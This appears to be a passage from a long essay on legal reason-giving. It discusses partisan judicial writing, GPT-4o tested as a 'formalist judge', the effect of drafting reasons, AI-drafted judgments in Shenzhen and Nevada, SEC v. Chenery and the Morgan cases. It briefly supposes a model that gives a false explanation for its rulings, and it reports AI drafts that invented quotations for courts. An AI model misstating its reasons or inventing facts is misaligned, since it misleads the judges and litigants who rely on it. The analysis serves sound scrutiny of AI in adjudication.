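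Lu and Chen treat this predictability as a measure of motivated reasoning, the tendency to find support for what one already wants to believe. I think that goes too far. The scores show that judges from the two parties write differently, but judges can do that while giving their real reasons. Suppose a Republican judge sincerely holds that courts should keep to a statute's text, and a Democratic judge sincerely looks to its purpose. A model could learn to tell their opinions apart even if each judge wrote down exactly what decided the case.

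Their comparison of three-judge circuit panels is more useful here. On panels with judges from both parties, the text score was 0.032 lower than on one-party panels, and the citation score was 0.038 lower. Dissents were more common on mixed panels, by 6 in every thousand votes. Judges who were the only member of their party on a mixed panel dissented more often than their colleagues, by 12 in every thousand votes, and their opinions were less partisan on both measures.

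Lu and Chen conclude that judges under scrutiny tone down the partisanship in their reasoning but still show it in their votes. If so, an opinion from a mixed panel may reveal less about its author's motives than one from a panel of political allies. A more favourable explanation is that an author who needs a colleague's vote may replace a partisan argument with one that both judges accept, and the new argument may then be the real reason for the panel's decision. The data don't show which explanation is correct, and the changes are small.

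Some evidence suggests that ambition also affects citations. While a Supreme Court seat was vacant, judges in contention for it cited precedents in a more partisan way, by 0.017 on the same scale. Their prose and votes showed no significant change. It is hard to see why a vacancy would change which precedents best support a ruling, so these judges seem to have chosen citations partly for an audience. However, the estimate covers a small group of judges, and it was the only one of three such tests to come out significant.

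### GPT-4o on the same appeal

Simon notes that judicial opinions are ideal training material for AI systems, and asks whether developers should have machines imitate judges or remove the biases in their opinions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, had already tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, handled the war-crimes appeal.

GPT-4o did the opposite of the judges. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, and the defendant's character did not. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it act more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a "formalist judge", one that decides by the legal rules alone.

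Law students had shown the same pattern as GPT-4o. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 federal judges on this appeal. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent rather than with sympathy. The judges' decisions followed the opposite pattern. Law schools reward students for applying the precedent they are given, and a model trained on legal writing may have picked up a similar habit. If so, GPT-4o's result is evidence of a habit that suits a simple test case, and it is unclear how far that habit would extend to messier disputes.

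The comparison with the judges is also flawed. Nancy Rapoport and a federal judge, commenting on the study, say its packet contained only summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The judges in 2016 could open the full documents. A precedent may well stand out more in a shorter packet.

A later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses Klerman and Spamann's car-accident case and, as they did, counts any departure from the law as an error. It also concedes that a departure may be lawful, because a judge who applies a loose standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. A model could therefore make fewer "errors" than judges simply by never using that discretion.

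GPT-4o's written reasons could be wrong even if it followed the precedent every time. Posner and Saran's main result concerns how its decisions changed when they changed the case. Suppose it upholds the conviction whenever it receives *Šainović* and reverses whenever it receives *Vasiljević*, but says it upholds convictions because letting generals escape punishment is dangerous. Its decisions would be formalist, but its explanation would be false, because that danger is the same under both precedents and so can't explain why the outcomes differ.

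An explanation that names the precedent can also be wrong, because something else may have changed along with the precedent. In the briefs that Spamann and Klöhn wrote for the judges, whichever side had the helpful precedent said that the precedent had "laid to rest" any doubt about specific direction. That confident sentence is in the defence brief when the precedent is *Vasiljević* and in the prosecution brief when it is *Šainović*. A model that always ruled for the side with the more confident brief would give the same answers as one that followed precedent, and it could cite the precedent every time. A tester could tell the two apart by keeping the precedent and rewriting the sentence.

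The appeal was also unusually simple, with agreed facts and a single legal question. The county's heating system might pass a similar test by refusing everyone whose file plainly shows that they live elsewhere and approving everyone who has never been away. But the address changed the woman's result only because her case was close, so a tester who used only clear files would miss that effect.

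## Does having to write reasons change the decision?

Judges have a saying that some opinions "won't write", which implies that trying to defend a result on paper can make a judge give it up. If this is common, requiring judges to give reasons prevents some bad decisions, as well as letting people know why they lost.

Patricia Wald, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, believed that the true test of a decision came when its author reasoned it out on paper. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995), she thought it "not so unusual" for a judge to switch a rationale, or even a result, partway through a draft for this reason. Richard Posner, drawing on thirty years as a federal appeals judge, wrote in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts* (2013) that the search for words often gives the writer new ideas. The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Baker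 v. Canada* (1999), suggesting that writing reasons "may be a guarantee of a better decision".

Wald, Posner and Hutcheson were relying on memory, but at least one switch was documented at the time. In *Lee v. Weisman*, the US Supreme Court considered whether a public school in Rhode Island could have a rabbi say prayers at its graduation. The justices voted five to four at their private conference to allow the prayers, and Justice Anthony Kennedy began drafting the opinion. In March 1992 he wrote to Justice Harry Blackmun, whose papers later became public, that after writing it that way "my draft looked quite wrong". He rewrote the opinion for the other side, and the Court ruled five to four that the prayers were unconstitutional. The letter doesn't prove that drafting alone changed Kennedy's mind, since he'd also had months to think. But he wrote it while the case was still open, so it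 is better evidence than a judge's recollection years later.

### What it takes for a draft to fail

A failed draft can change a result only if the writer notices that the argument fails, cares that it does, has no respectable way around the gap in it, and is free to choose a different result.

On Simon's coherence account, judges have trouble noticing flaws in a decision as they write their reasons, because the opposing arguments already look weak to them by then. In *Baker*, the written reasons did not make the officials who relied on them doubt the decision. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman who had lived in Canada without permission for more than a decade, asked to stay on compassionate grounds. An immigration officer's notes dwelt on her psychiatric illness, the number of her children and the strain she would put on the welfare system. A senior officer relied on the notes and refused her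 request. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the notes as the reasons for the refusal and set it aside because they gave the impression of bias. Writing the reasons had not improved the decision, but it helped Baker because outsiders could read them.

A judge who leaves the drafting to someone else has less chance of noticing a problem. By Oldfather's figures, the federal appeals courts took in 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003, and most judges came to edit opinions drafted by their law clerks, who are usually recent graduates working for a judge for a year. A clerk may discover a flaw that nobody saw before the vote, but Posner thinks the clerk will be tempted to hide it rather than admit to having given the judge bad advice. Alex Kozinski, another federal appeals judge, claimed that clerks keep judges honest by challenging weak reasons. Posner replied that clerks are reluctant to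 argue with their judge, and that some judges, including Kozinski, have fired clerks.

Whether judges care about a weak argument depends partly on who will read it. In the year to September 1994, the federal appeals courts issued 7,019 published opinions and 20,114 unpublished ones. The unpublished opinions typically gave a few sentences of reasoning, and lawyers could not cite them as authority. Wald wrote that explaining a preordained result within hours, without thinking about later cases, does not prompt "self-doubt". She had seen judges agree to leave a decision unpublished to avoid a long public debate about what the law was. In one year, a prominent judge on her court wrote 23 published and 31 unpublished opinions, while an equally distinguished colleague wrote 34 published and 3 unpublished. All the judges on that court sat on the same number of cases, so how much scrutiny a decision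 received probably depended partly on which judge wrote it up.

Even a careful writer with a critical audience may find a way around a gap in the reasoning. Posner says that in a substantial fraction of the civil appeals argued before his court, a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side, so drafting can't rule out either result in those cases. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found in experiments with Chinese judges that judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a decision that improper factors have influenced. Wald describes a cruder method, in which opinions bury an issue that divides the panel under a phrase such as "other issues raised by the appellant do not merit further discussion".

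The same weakness appears in the heating claim, where an official who refuses the woman because of her address can still write a respectable letter under rule 4. Drafting reasons tests whether some acceptable argument exists, so it can stop an official from refusing a claim that the rules plainly allow. It does much less to stop an official from acting on an improper reason when the rules permit the result.

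Finally, a judge who sees the problem may not be free to act on it. Judges who write appellate opinions write for the whole panel, and Wald explains that they will choose the rationale that can win a majority instead of the one they prefer. Kennedy's change of mind reversed the result in *Lee v. Weisman* because the justices had split five to four. If they had voted seven to two, he would have become a third dissenter and someone else would have written the opinion. Posner observes that a judge who has announced even a tentative vote may also stick to it to save face.

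### How often justices change their votes

Some Supreme Court justices kept notes of the votes at their private conferences, so political scientists can compare those votes with the published ones. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck did this for the Court under Chief Justice Warren Burger (1969 to 1986) in *Strategic Policy Considerations and Voting Fluidity on the Burger Court* (1996). They found that justices changed sides about 7.5 per cent of the time, and that at least one justice did so in more than a third of the cases.

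Most of these vote switches probably had nothing to do with a justice being unable to justify a decision in writing. Only one justice drafts the majority opinion, and justices who had lost the conference vote were more likely to switch than those who had won. A justice who moves from the minority to the majority may have found the majority's draft persuasive, or may have decided that a dissent wasn't worth the effort.

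The figures could also understate the effect of writing. They leave out judges who keep the result but replace the rationale, which Wald also regarded as fairly common. And an experienced judge who foresees trouble drafting an opinion for a doubtful result may never vote for it. In that case the duty to write has changed the decision, but there is no switch to count.

### Reasons before the decision and after it

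Experiments can measure the effect of having to give reasons more directly by varying when people learn that they will have to explain their decision. In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case, with the incriminating evidence first for some and last for others. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave extra weight to whatever they had read first, but those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it did not. Telling people only after they had read the evidence made little difference, presumably because they had already formed an impression.

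Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research of this kind in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to answer for it. People think hardest when they don't know the audience's views and expect it to be well informed and to care about accuracy and how they reached the decision. Once people have committed themselves, having to answer for the decision tends to make them defend it.

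An appellate judge is in both positions. The judge knows from the beginning that somebody will have to write an opinion, which should encourage careful thought, but starts writing only after voting, when the temptation is to defend the vote. Posner thinks many judges regard the opinion, probably without realising it, as a brief for the outcome they have already chosen.

Zhuang Liu tested whether Chinese judges decide differently when they write their reasons before deciding rather than after. In one experiment from Liu's doctoral dissertation, a man rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hits and injures a well-paid lawyer. The lawyer sues for 229,369 yuan in lost income, about 37 times the man's monthly earnings. One group of judges wrote their reasoning before deciding how much the man should pay, and the other decided first and explained afterwards.

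The dissertation reports that writing first curbed the judges' emotional impulses. But the two groups also received different instructions. The judges who wrote first had to state the legal basis of the plaintiff's claim and then of the defendant's, while the others were asked only for their reasoning. Having to set out both sides may account for some of the effect. Liu hesitated to draw policy conclusions before other researchers had replicated the results.

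*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reported three further studies. In the first, some of the judges received information designed to make them dislike a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than judges who went straight to a decision. In the second, a compulsory period of deliberation had a similar effect, so the benefit of writing may come largely from slowing judges down. In the third, leaving the reasons to someone else, as American judges do with their clerks, reinforced the bias.

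These results are encouraging for anyone who wants officials to write reasons before they decide, but they are weaker support for the saying that some opinions "won't write." If waiting works about as well as writing, judges may be calming down rather than discovering that their argument fails.

Reducing bias is also different from making people follow rules more closely. Katz and Zamir, who designed four experiments on rule-following, point out that earlier studies had not examined whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from a formal rule that seems unfair. Suppose an official sympathises with the woman who spent five months looking after her mother. The official could justify a refusal in one sentence about the length of her absence, but to justify a grant they would have to argue for treating carers differently. Having to write reasons could push the official towards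 refusing, and whether that is an improvement depends on what one thinks of the rule.

### The case for writing nothing

Writing can also make a decision worse. Oldfather thinks that it usually helps or does no harm, but he warns that a judge who has written down one line of analysis may stop seeing the alternatives. He also draws on research into *verbal overshadowing*, in which people make worse judgments after trying to put them into words. In the best-known experiments, witnesses who had described a robber's face were then worse at recognising him. Oldfather expects the danger to be greatest when a decision depends on complex facts and on impressions that the judge can't fully articulate. Judges often don't write opinions for such decisions anyway.

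The justices of the US Supreme Court disagree about a similar risk in their emergency orders. These orders decide whether a law or policy can take effect while a lawsuit about it continues, and the Court usually issues them without hearing oral argument. In July 2025, for example, it let the Trump administration go ahead with dismissing nearly 1,400 Department of Education employees, and the majority gave no reasons. Later that month, Justice Elena Kagan told a conference that the Court had a responsibility to explain such orders better. A week later, Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended leaving orders unexplained, warning that a written opinion could have a "lock-in effect" because the justices might commit themselves to a view they had formed in a hurry.

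Kavanaugh's worry is reasonable, given what Lerner and Tetlock found about people who have already taken a position. But the justices take a position when they vote, whether or not they explain it, so silence removes only part of the pressure. Silence also makes the Court's orders harder for other judges to apply. The Court said in another order that July that its emergency orders should inform how lower courts handle "like cases". A lower-court judge can't easily tell which cases are alike without knowing why the Court decided the first one.

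In a dissertation, Liu proposes that jurors write down their reasons before discussing the case and keep them private, which might reduce the risk of lock-in. The justices could do the same before they vote on an emergency order. They might think more carefully without committing themselves in public, but lower courts and the losing side would be no better informed.

### When a language model writes the draft

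A language model can write a fluent opinion for either side of a contested case in seconds. This undermines the test that Wald described. If a judge struggles for a week to justify a result, the result may be wrong. A judge who asks a model to justify the same result will probably get several tidy pages, which are almost no evidence that the law supports it. The judge then has to find any bad argument by reading the draft, which is harder than noticing it while writing.

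Judges in Shenzhen, in southern China, already use a model to write their reasoning. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the courts' AI system analyses the facts and legal issues of a case, retrieves precedents and generates reasoning for the judgment. Liu and Li (2024) report that the judge decides the case, the model writes reasons for that decision, and the judge revises them. Liu and Li expect this arrangement to last however good the models become, because judges will remain accountable for the judgments.

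With this system, the judge chooses a side and then delegates the reasons, and the earlier research gives reason to worry about both steps. Liu and Li argue that the system may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what judges already believe. Their experiment with judges produced mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but not established. The system's effect on speed seems clearer. Zheng (2026) reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, about three every working day and 249 more than the year before. The city's Intermediate People's Court, which published these figures, credits the AI system and says dozens more Chinese cities will introduce it.

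*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to bring in a model at an earlier stage, in appeals over unemployment benefits. A tool built on a Google cloud service would use the hearing transcript and documents to recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and would supply a matching analysis. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign or revise it. The state expected the time for a ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes.

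In Shenzhen, the judge at least has to form a view before the model starts to write, whereas a Nevada referee could receive the result and its justification together before forming one. Five minutes is also too short to read the transcript of a long hearing, so a referee who kept to that time would mostly be checking whether the draft sounded right. Signing the draft would be much easier than disagreeing with it, which would mean revising the document and would set off an investigation of the discrepancy.

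A court might not be able to correct the result. Experts quoted in press reports on the plan warned that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the model invented a fact about why someone lost a job and the referee missed it, the error might survive an appeal. Such errors have already reached American courts. Pasquale cites two federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

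Requiring fuller reasons wouldn't solve this problem. The European Court of Human Rights expects courts to address the arguments that could determine the outcome, but a model can write a paragraph on each of them whether or not the judge has thought about any. If judges had to disclose their use of AI, readers would know which opinions to approach with more suspicion, but not whether the judge had considered the case.

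Pasquale would have courts ask whether the official actually thought about the case. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women considered sacred. A minister had to consider people's representations about the land but relied on a summary of them. One of the judges, Justice Burchett, wrote that the minister had to apply his own mind to the material and could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". Under that standard, a referee who read only the model's analysis would have failed to consider the appeal, even if the analysis was correct.

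American law offers less help, because courts focus on whether the agency has explained itself, and the model supplies that explanation. It would also be hard to prove that a referee hadn't thought about a case. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has discussed "thoughtfulness audits" of officials, but he doubts that auditors could easily define rubber-stamping or verify that it had happened. Nevada could record whether each referee opened the hearing transcript before signing, but that wouldn't catch a referee who opened it without reading it.

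## SEC v. Chenery: holding an agency to the reasons it gave

A court can't easily find out whether an official thought about a case, but it can ignore any reason the official didn't give when deciding the case. American courts have reviewed agencies on that basis since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1943. The dispute was about company managers who had bought shares in their own firm, and it reached the Supreme Court twice. The SEC lost in 1943, then won in 1947 after reaching the same decision on the same facts for different reasons.

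### The managers' shares

The Federal Water Service Corporation owned shares in water, gas and electricity suppliers. In 1937 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates investment markets, to approve a reorganisation under a 1935 statute on utility holding companies. Under the statute, the SEC could approve a plan only if it was "fair and equitable" to the people affected.

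The managers controlled the company through its Class B shares. Their first three plans gave those shares a stake in the reorganised company, and they withdrew all three because the SEC would not accept this. A fourth plan, in March 1940, cancelled the Class B shares and gave nearly all of the new company to the holders of preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares. While the SEC was considering the plans, the managers bought 12,407 preferred shares on the open market, about 8 per cent of the total. They admitted they wanted to protect their position in the company.

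The SEC accepted that the managers had bought their preferred shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it decided that managers owe shareholders a "duty of fair dealing", which forbade them to trade in the company's shares while a reorganisation was pending. Other preferred shareholders could exchange their shares for shares in the new company, but the managers had to give theirs up for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

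How much this cost them depends on how the new shares are valued. Justice Hugo Black, who sided with the SEC, used the shares' book value and found that the managers' purchases of about $328,000 would have become worth $1.16 million. Chief Judge Groner (1946), in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, used the SEC's estimate of the shares' market value and arrived at only $395,385, which would have made the gain little larger than the interest the managers had forgone.

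### Why the first order failed

The SEC had written that it was merely applying principles courts had already established. The Supreme Court read the cases the SEC cited and found that they didn't support its position. They concerned matters such as a scheme to cheat creditors and the special duties of trustees. The SEC conceded in court that judges had never barred managers from trading in their company's shares just because they were managers.

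The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument. They said that managers decide when a reorganisation starts and largely control how it proceeds, so even a fair purchase can be dangerous, and that the SEC knew this from long experience. The Court agreed that the SEC could have adopted a policy on those grounds, but the SEC had not done so. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the order must stand or fall by what the SEC did, "not by what it might have done".

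This rule was stricter than the one appeals courts apply to lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeals court normally upholds the judgment, because sending the case back would waste time. Frankfurter explained that an appeals court can do this only if it has the power to supply the right reason itself. It can't, for example, make a finding of fact that only a jury could make. He thought an agency's policy judgments were similar, because Congress had given the SEC, not the judges, the job of deciding what was fair to investors.

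Black, joined in dissent by two other justices, correctly predicted that the ruling would require the SEC "to use more words", and he doubted that the extra words would make its purpose any clearer. He thought the SEC had already drawn on its experience and had cited the court cases only as support.

The majority had been careful not to tell the SEC what to do. Nine days before the ruling, Frankfurter (1943) wrote to the Chief Justice that a general rule against such trading would have made it a totally different case. He had said this in the opinion only "by innuendo", because the SEC might take anything plainer as a hint to issue such a rule. Even so, the opinion discussed the SEC's powers and the dangers of insider influence at some length, so the agency had a fair idea of which reasons the Court might accept.

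### The same result, with new reasons

The SEC reconsidered the case without taking new evidence, and in February 1945 it again refused to let the managers exchange their shares. This time it relied on its own experience and on the statute's standards of fairness. Managers in a reorganisation could influence the share price through their accounting and dividend decisions, and they could amend the plan at any time. A manager who was also buying shares would be tempted to use these powers to keep the price low. The SEC thought it would be practically impossible to prove that this had caused no harm, so the managers' good faith did not change its decision. It still declined to adopt a general rule, which it said might work unfairly in other cases.

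Groner and his colleagues on the D.C. Circuit reversed the order. They thought the SEC had taken substantially the same position as before, except that it now cited its special experience instead of court decisions. They also thought the SEC could not penalise honest transactions that no existing rule prohibited.

In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with them and upheld the order. Justice Frank Murphy, one of the 1943 dissenters, wrote that the first ruling had rejected only the SEC's reasons, so the agency was free to reconsider the problem and reach the same result on proper grounds. It could also announce a new standard in an individual case, because agencies cannot foresee every problem and write a rule for it beforehand.

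Justice Robert Jackson objected that the Court was approving "the identical administrative order" it had recently held invalid. Because the evidence and the statute were the same, he attributed the different result to a change in the Court. He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the majority itself said was new to the SEC. If courts accepted such claims of experience, he wrote, judicial review would become "a hopeless formality".

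Frankfurter, who wrote the 1943 opinion, joined this dissent. In a letter to Black, Frankfurter (1946) had complained that the SEC set out general considerations about conflicts of interest and then decided the case as though they had no bearing on it. He was baffled that the SEC had left out a linking sentence that would have been easy to write. By this standard, the second order still did not explain how the reason led to the decision, which is also what a letter citing only "rule 4" fails to explain.

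Jackson was right that the managers gained nothing from winning in 1943. But the SEC, which in 1941 had presented its decision as something the law already required, had to admit by 1945 that it was making a policy choice, so Congress and the public could hold it responsible for that choice.

### What the rule excludes

The *Chenery* rule, as Murphy restated it, applies to decisions that only the agency has the power to make. A court must judge such a decision solely by the grounds the agency gave. If those grounds are inadequate, the court can't uphold the decision on better ones, whether the agency's lawyers suggest them or the judges think of them. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess.

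Suppose the county's lawyer discovers, a month after the woman sues over her heating allowance, that she filed her claim late. If the rules allow officials to refuse late claims but don't require it, a court following *Chenery* could not uphold the refusal on that ground, because no official has decided whether to excuse the delay. If the rules require refusal, the court could uphold it, since the county would have to refuse the claim again if the court sent it back. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* explains that the *Chenery* rule covers actions that involve an agency's judgment, not those that the law compels.

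*Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962) gave the rule its best-known wording. During a labour dispute, unionised trucking companies had refused to exchange freight with some non-union carriers in Nebraska. The Interstate Commerce Commission responded by licensing a new company to compete on the routes. It had not explained why it didn't instead order the existing companies to stop refusing the freight. Government lawyers offered an explanation in court, but the Supreme Court held that courts may not accept "appellate counsel's post hoc rationalizations for agency action".

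Courts later extended the rule from decisions about particular parties to general regulations. According to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025), someone who challenged a regulation as arbitrary in 1946 had to show that no plausible set of facts could support it. Under the modern approach, the agency must show that it had an adequate rationale when it issued the regulation. This is a large change because a clever lawyer can usually imagine facts that would justify a regulation.

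In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, the Supreme Court applied the rule to an agency head. In September 2017 the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended DACA, a programme that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. She relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was illegal. A trial judge found this explanation insufficient and gave the department 90 days to improve it. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum that added policy reasons for it.

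The Court refused to consider those policy reasons. Because Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision rather than make a new one, she was limited to Duke's reasons. The Court found Duke's memorandum inadequate because she had not considered whether to keep the protection from deportation while ending the other benefits, or how much people had come to depend on the programme. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented on the use of Nielsen's memorandum, arguing that the ban on post hoc reasons was meant for lawyers in litigation, not for the official in charge of the agency.

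Kavanaugh's distinction has some merit, since Nielsen had the authority to make the policy and a government lawyer does not. But she was writing in the middle of a lawsuit and had a strong incentive to find grounds that would win. Under the majority's approach, she had to choose between explaining the old decision and taking responsibility for a new one. This mattered in practice because the administration did not manage to end DACA before it left office in January 2021.

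### What a dated reason proves

The rule has courts judge a decision by the reason given when it was made, by an official with the power to make it. But it does little about a false reason written down at the start. An official who refuses the woman because of her address and writes "rule 4" the same afternoon has complied with *Chenery*. The Supreme Court later faced this problem over a question for the 2020 census.

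A remand makes the difficulty worse. The SEC's second order, issued in 1945, was legally a new decision, so its new grounds counted as the reasons given at the time. But they were reasons for a result the SEC had already chosen in 1941. The commissioners knew which result they were defending and which arguments had already failed. Lerner and Tetlock found that people in that position tend to defend themselves.

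The second reasons may still have been true. Black believed the SEC had been worried about conflicts of interest from the beginning and had cited court decisions only because they seemed to agree. If so, the grounds the Supreme Court rejected in 1943 were the less accurate ones, and the SEC gave its real reason in 1945. Or the commissioners may have believed in 1941 that the law left them no choice, and worked out the policy argument after they lost. Both accounts fit the two orders equally well, and under the *Chenery* rule, the Court had no reason to choose between them.

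### How often a remand changes the result

The SEC reached the same result after the remand, but other agencies often do not. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in the agency's position in about 40 per cent of the cases that federal appeals courts sent back to agencies. Creyke and McMillan (2004), in *Judicial Review Outcomes*, asked Australian government agencies what they had done after courts set aside their decisions. The person who had gone to court eventually received a favourable decision in roughly 60 per cent of the cases.

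These figures are hard to reconcile with Jackson's claim that review would be a hopeless formality. They also show that the outcome in *Chenery* was not unusual, since most of the American challengers got no major change. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one measures shifts in an agency's position and the other measures whether a particular person won. The Australian results also rely on the agencies' own reports.

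Both studies cover cases that courts sent back to agencies for many kinds of error, not just faulty reasons. Results probably change less often when the only fault is a missing or mistaken explanation, since the agency can correct that by writing a better one. A changed result also doesn't prove that the agency found its original reasoning unconvincing. New officials may have taken over, or the agency may have dropped a case that was no longer worth pursuing.

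### Is the rule worth the trouble?

Courts hold agencies to their stated reasons but don't do the same to legislatures. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. He argues that distrust of agency lawyers can't fully explain the difference. His explanation relies on the *nondelegation doctrine*, the constitutional principle that limits how far Congress can hand its lawmaking power to others. When Congress gives an agency broad discretion, the agency should at least exercise that discretion itself and state its grounds. If a lawyer could supply the grounds afterwards, the decision would rest on a judgment that no authorised official had made.

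This defence doesn't depend on whether the stated reason actually drove the decision. It explains why someone with authority must publicly adopt a reason, which the SEC did in 1945, whatever its original motive. In the Federalist Society's *Panel Discusses Merits of Chenery*, Ronald Levin, a law professor, defends the rule on the related ground that it limits agencies' power.

At the same event, his fellow professor Thomas Merrill stressed the rule's drawback. The winner of an ordinary lawsuit can defend the judgment on any ground that the record supports. Agencies can't, so courts reverse them and send cases back more often. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the Supreme Court was wrong to make the rule categorical, because relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. The article quotes Patricia Wald, the judge who valued writing as a test of decisions. She said that if she had to relax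 any part of the law on agency reasoning, it would be this rule, because the agency lawyer's explanation "may be a winner and everyone knows" that the agency would welcome it.

The critics can also cite the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal agencies, which requires courts to take account of *prejudicial error*. A court should not normally overturn a decision because of a harmless error, meaning a mistake that made no difference. If the SEC was certain to reach the same result, its poor choice of reasons in 1941 was arguably harmless. In 2025 the Supreme Court acknowledged the "tension" between this provision and *Chenery*.

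To call an error harmless, a judge has to predict what the agency would have decided without it. That is safe in an easy case, such as a letter that cites the wrong paragraph of the right regulation, but in other cases the prediction may be poor. Schuck and Elliott's 40 per cent figure suggests that agencies quite often change course when they have to reconsider, although some of those agencies had made errors that nobody would call harmless. A judge who relies too readily on such predictions would also be making the policy judgment that Frankfurter said belonged to the agency.

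### Pure questions of law

The newest doubts about *Chenery* concern cases where the only dispute is what a statute means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. The *Chenery* rule protects judgments that Congress reserved for agencies. If the meaning of a statute is no longer such a judgment, it is harder to see why a court should consider only the agency's reasons.

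The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in July 2026, in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Under American air-pollution law, the owner of a large industrial plant needs a permit for a change that significantly increases the plant's emissions. A 2020 regulation let owners subtract a project's expected reductions in emissions from its increases when calculating whether it needed a permit. Environmental groups argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had justified the regulation as a policy choice under an ambiguous statute. The EPA could no longer rely on that ground because *Chevron* had been overruled, and the groups said that *Chenery* barred it from defending the regulation as the best reading of the statute instead.

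Judge Karen Henderson wrote that it was "far from certain" that the rule applied, and that there was reason to think it no longer covers pure questions of statutory interpretation. But the court left the question open, because the EPA had also described its approach as the best reading when it issued the regulation. A court can uphold a decision on one of several stated grounds if the agency would clearly have acted on that ground alone. The judges thought the EPA clearly would have, since it had considered the regulation both legally correct and good policy.

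This exception is safer than a general test for harmless error, because the agency must have stated the valid reason when it made its decision. But judges must still decide what the agency would have done without the invalid one, and usually their only evidence is the agency's own account of its thinking.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) notes that the open question matters because *Chenery*, wherever it applies, restricts the grounds on which a court can uphold an agency. Business groups rely on that restriction too. In *Chamber v. EPA*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's petition to the Supreme Court about a limit on fine-particle pollution, they accused the D.C. Circuit of violating *Chenery* by relying on its own theory of the EPA's statutory powers.

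If courts do drop the rule for questions of law, a court hearing the heating claim could decide for itself that a person who spends five months in another county is not "ordinarily resident". It could then uphold the refusal even if the county's letter had interpreted the phrase badly. The woman would learn whether rule 4 excluded her, but the county would no longer have to defend the reason it gave her, or reconsider her claim without regard to her address.

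## Morgan and Overton Park: reviewing the record and not the official's mind

The woman who lost her heating allowance might want her lawyer to question the official under oath about whether he read her file and whether her address bothered him. The *Chenery* rule would stop the county from adding reasons later, but it wouldn't help her find out whether the reason in the letter was the real one. American federal courts usually don't allow such questions. Instead, the judge reads the *administrative record*, the documents and materials that the agency considered, directly or indirectly, when it decided. The Supreme Court settled on this approach during an eleven-year dispute over fees for selling livestock in Kansas City.

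### The stockyard fees

Market agencies at the Kansas City Stock Yards bought and sold animals for clients on commission. Under a 1921 statute, the Secretary of Agriculture could set their maximum rates after a "full hearing". In June 1933 Secretary Henry Wallace issued an order cutting the rates, citing his "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies filed fifty lawsuits, alleging that Wallace had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The trial court struck out the allegation, so the agencies had no chance to prove it.

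In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes ruled that they must have that chance. An assistant secretary had heard the oral argument, but Wallace had made the decision. Hughes accepted that staff could collect and analyse the evidence. But he wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that Wallace had to consider the evidence and arguments himself. The recital in the order could not settle whether he had done so, because officials could then satisfy the statute just by saying they had.

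Somebody had to ask Wallace to find out what he had considered, and he answered frankly. The hearings had produced about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, which he had dipped into from time to time. He decided the market agencies' briefs probably contained the essence of the evidence, and he took those home to read with the transcript of the oral argument. The Bureau of Animal Industry, the part of his department that had presented the government's case, drafted 180 findings. Wallace changed a few of the rates and signed.

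When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Morgan v. United States* (1938), Hughes wrote that courts should not "probe the mental processes of the Secretary" if the Secretary had given the hearing the law required. The Court struck down the order because Wallace had adopted the Bureau's findings before the market agencies could see or answer them. A court can establish that without asking what Wallace thought. But the justices didn't quite keep to this distinction when they refused the government a rehearing a month later. They relied on Wallace's "frank disclosure" to conclude that he had not made the necessary findings from his own consideration of the evidence.

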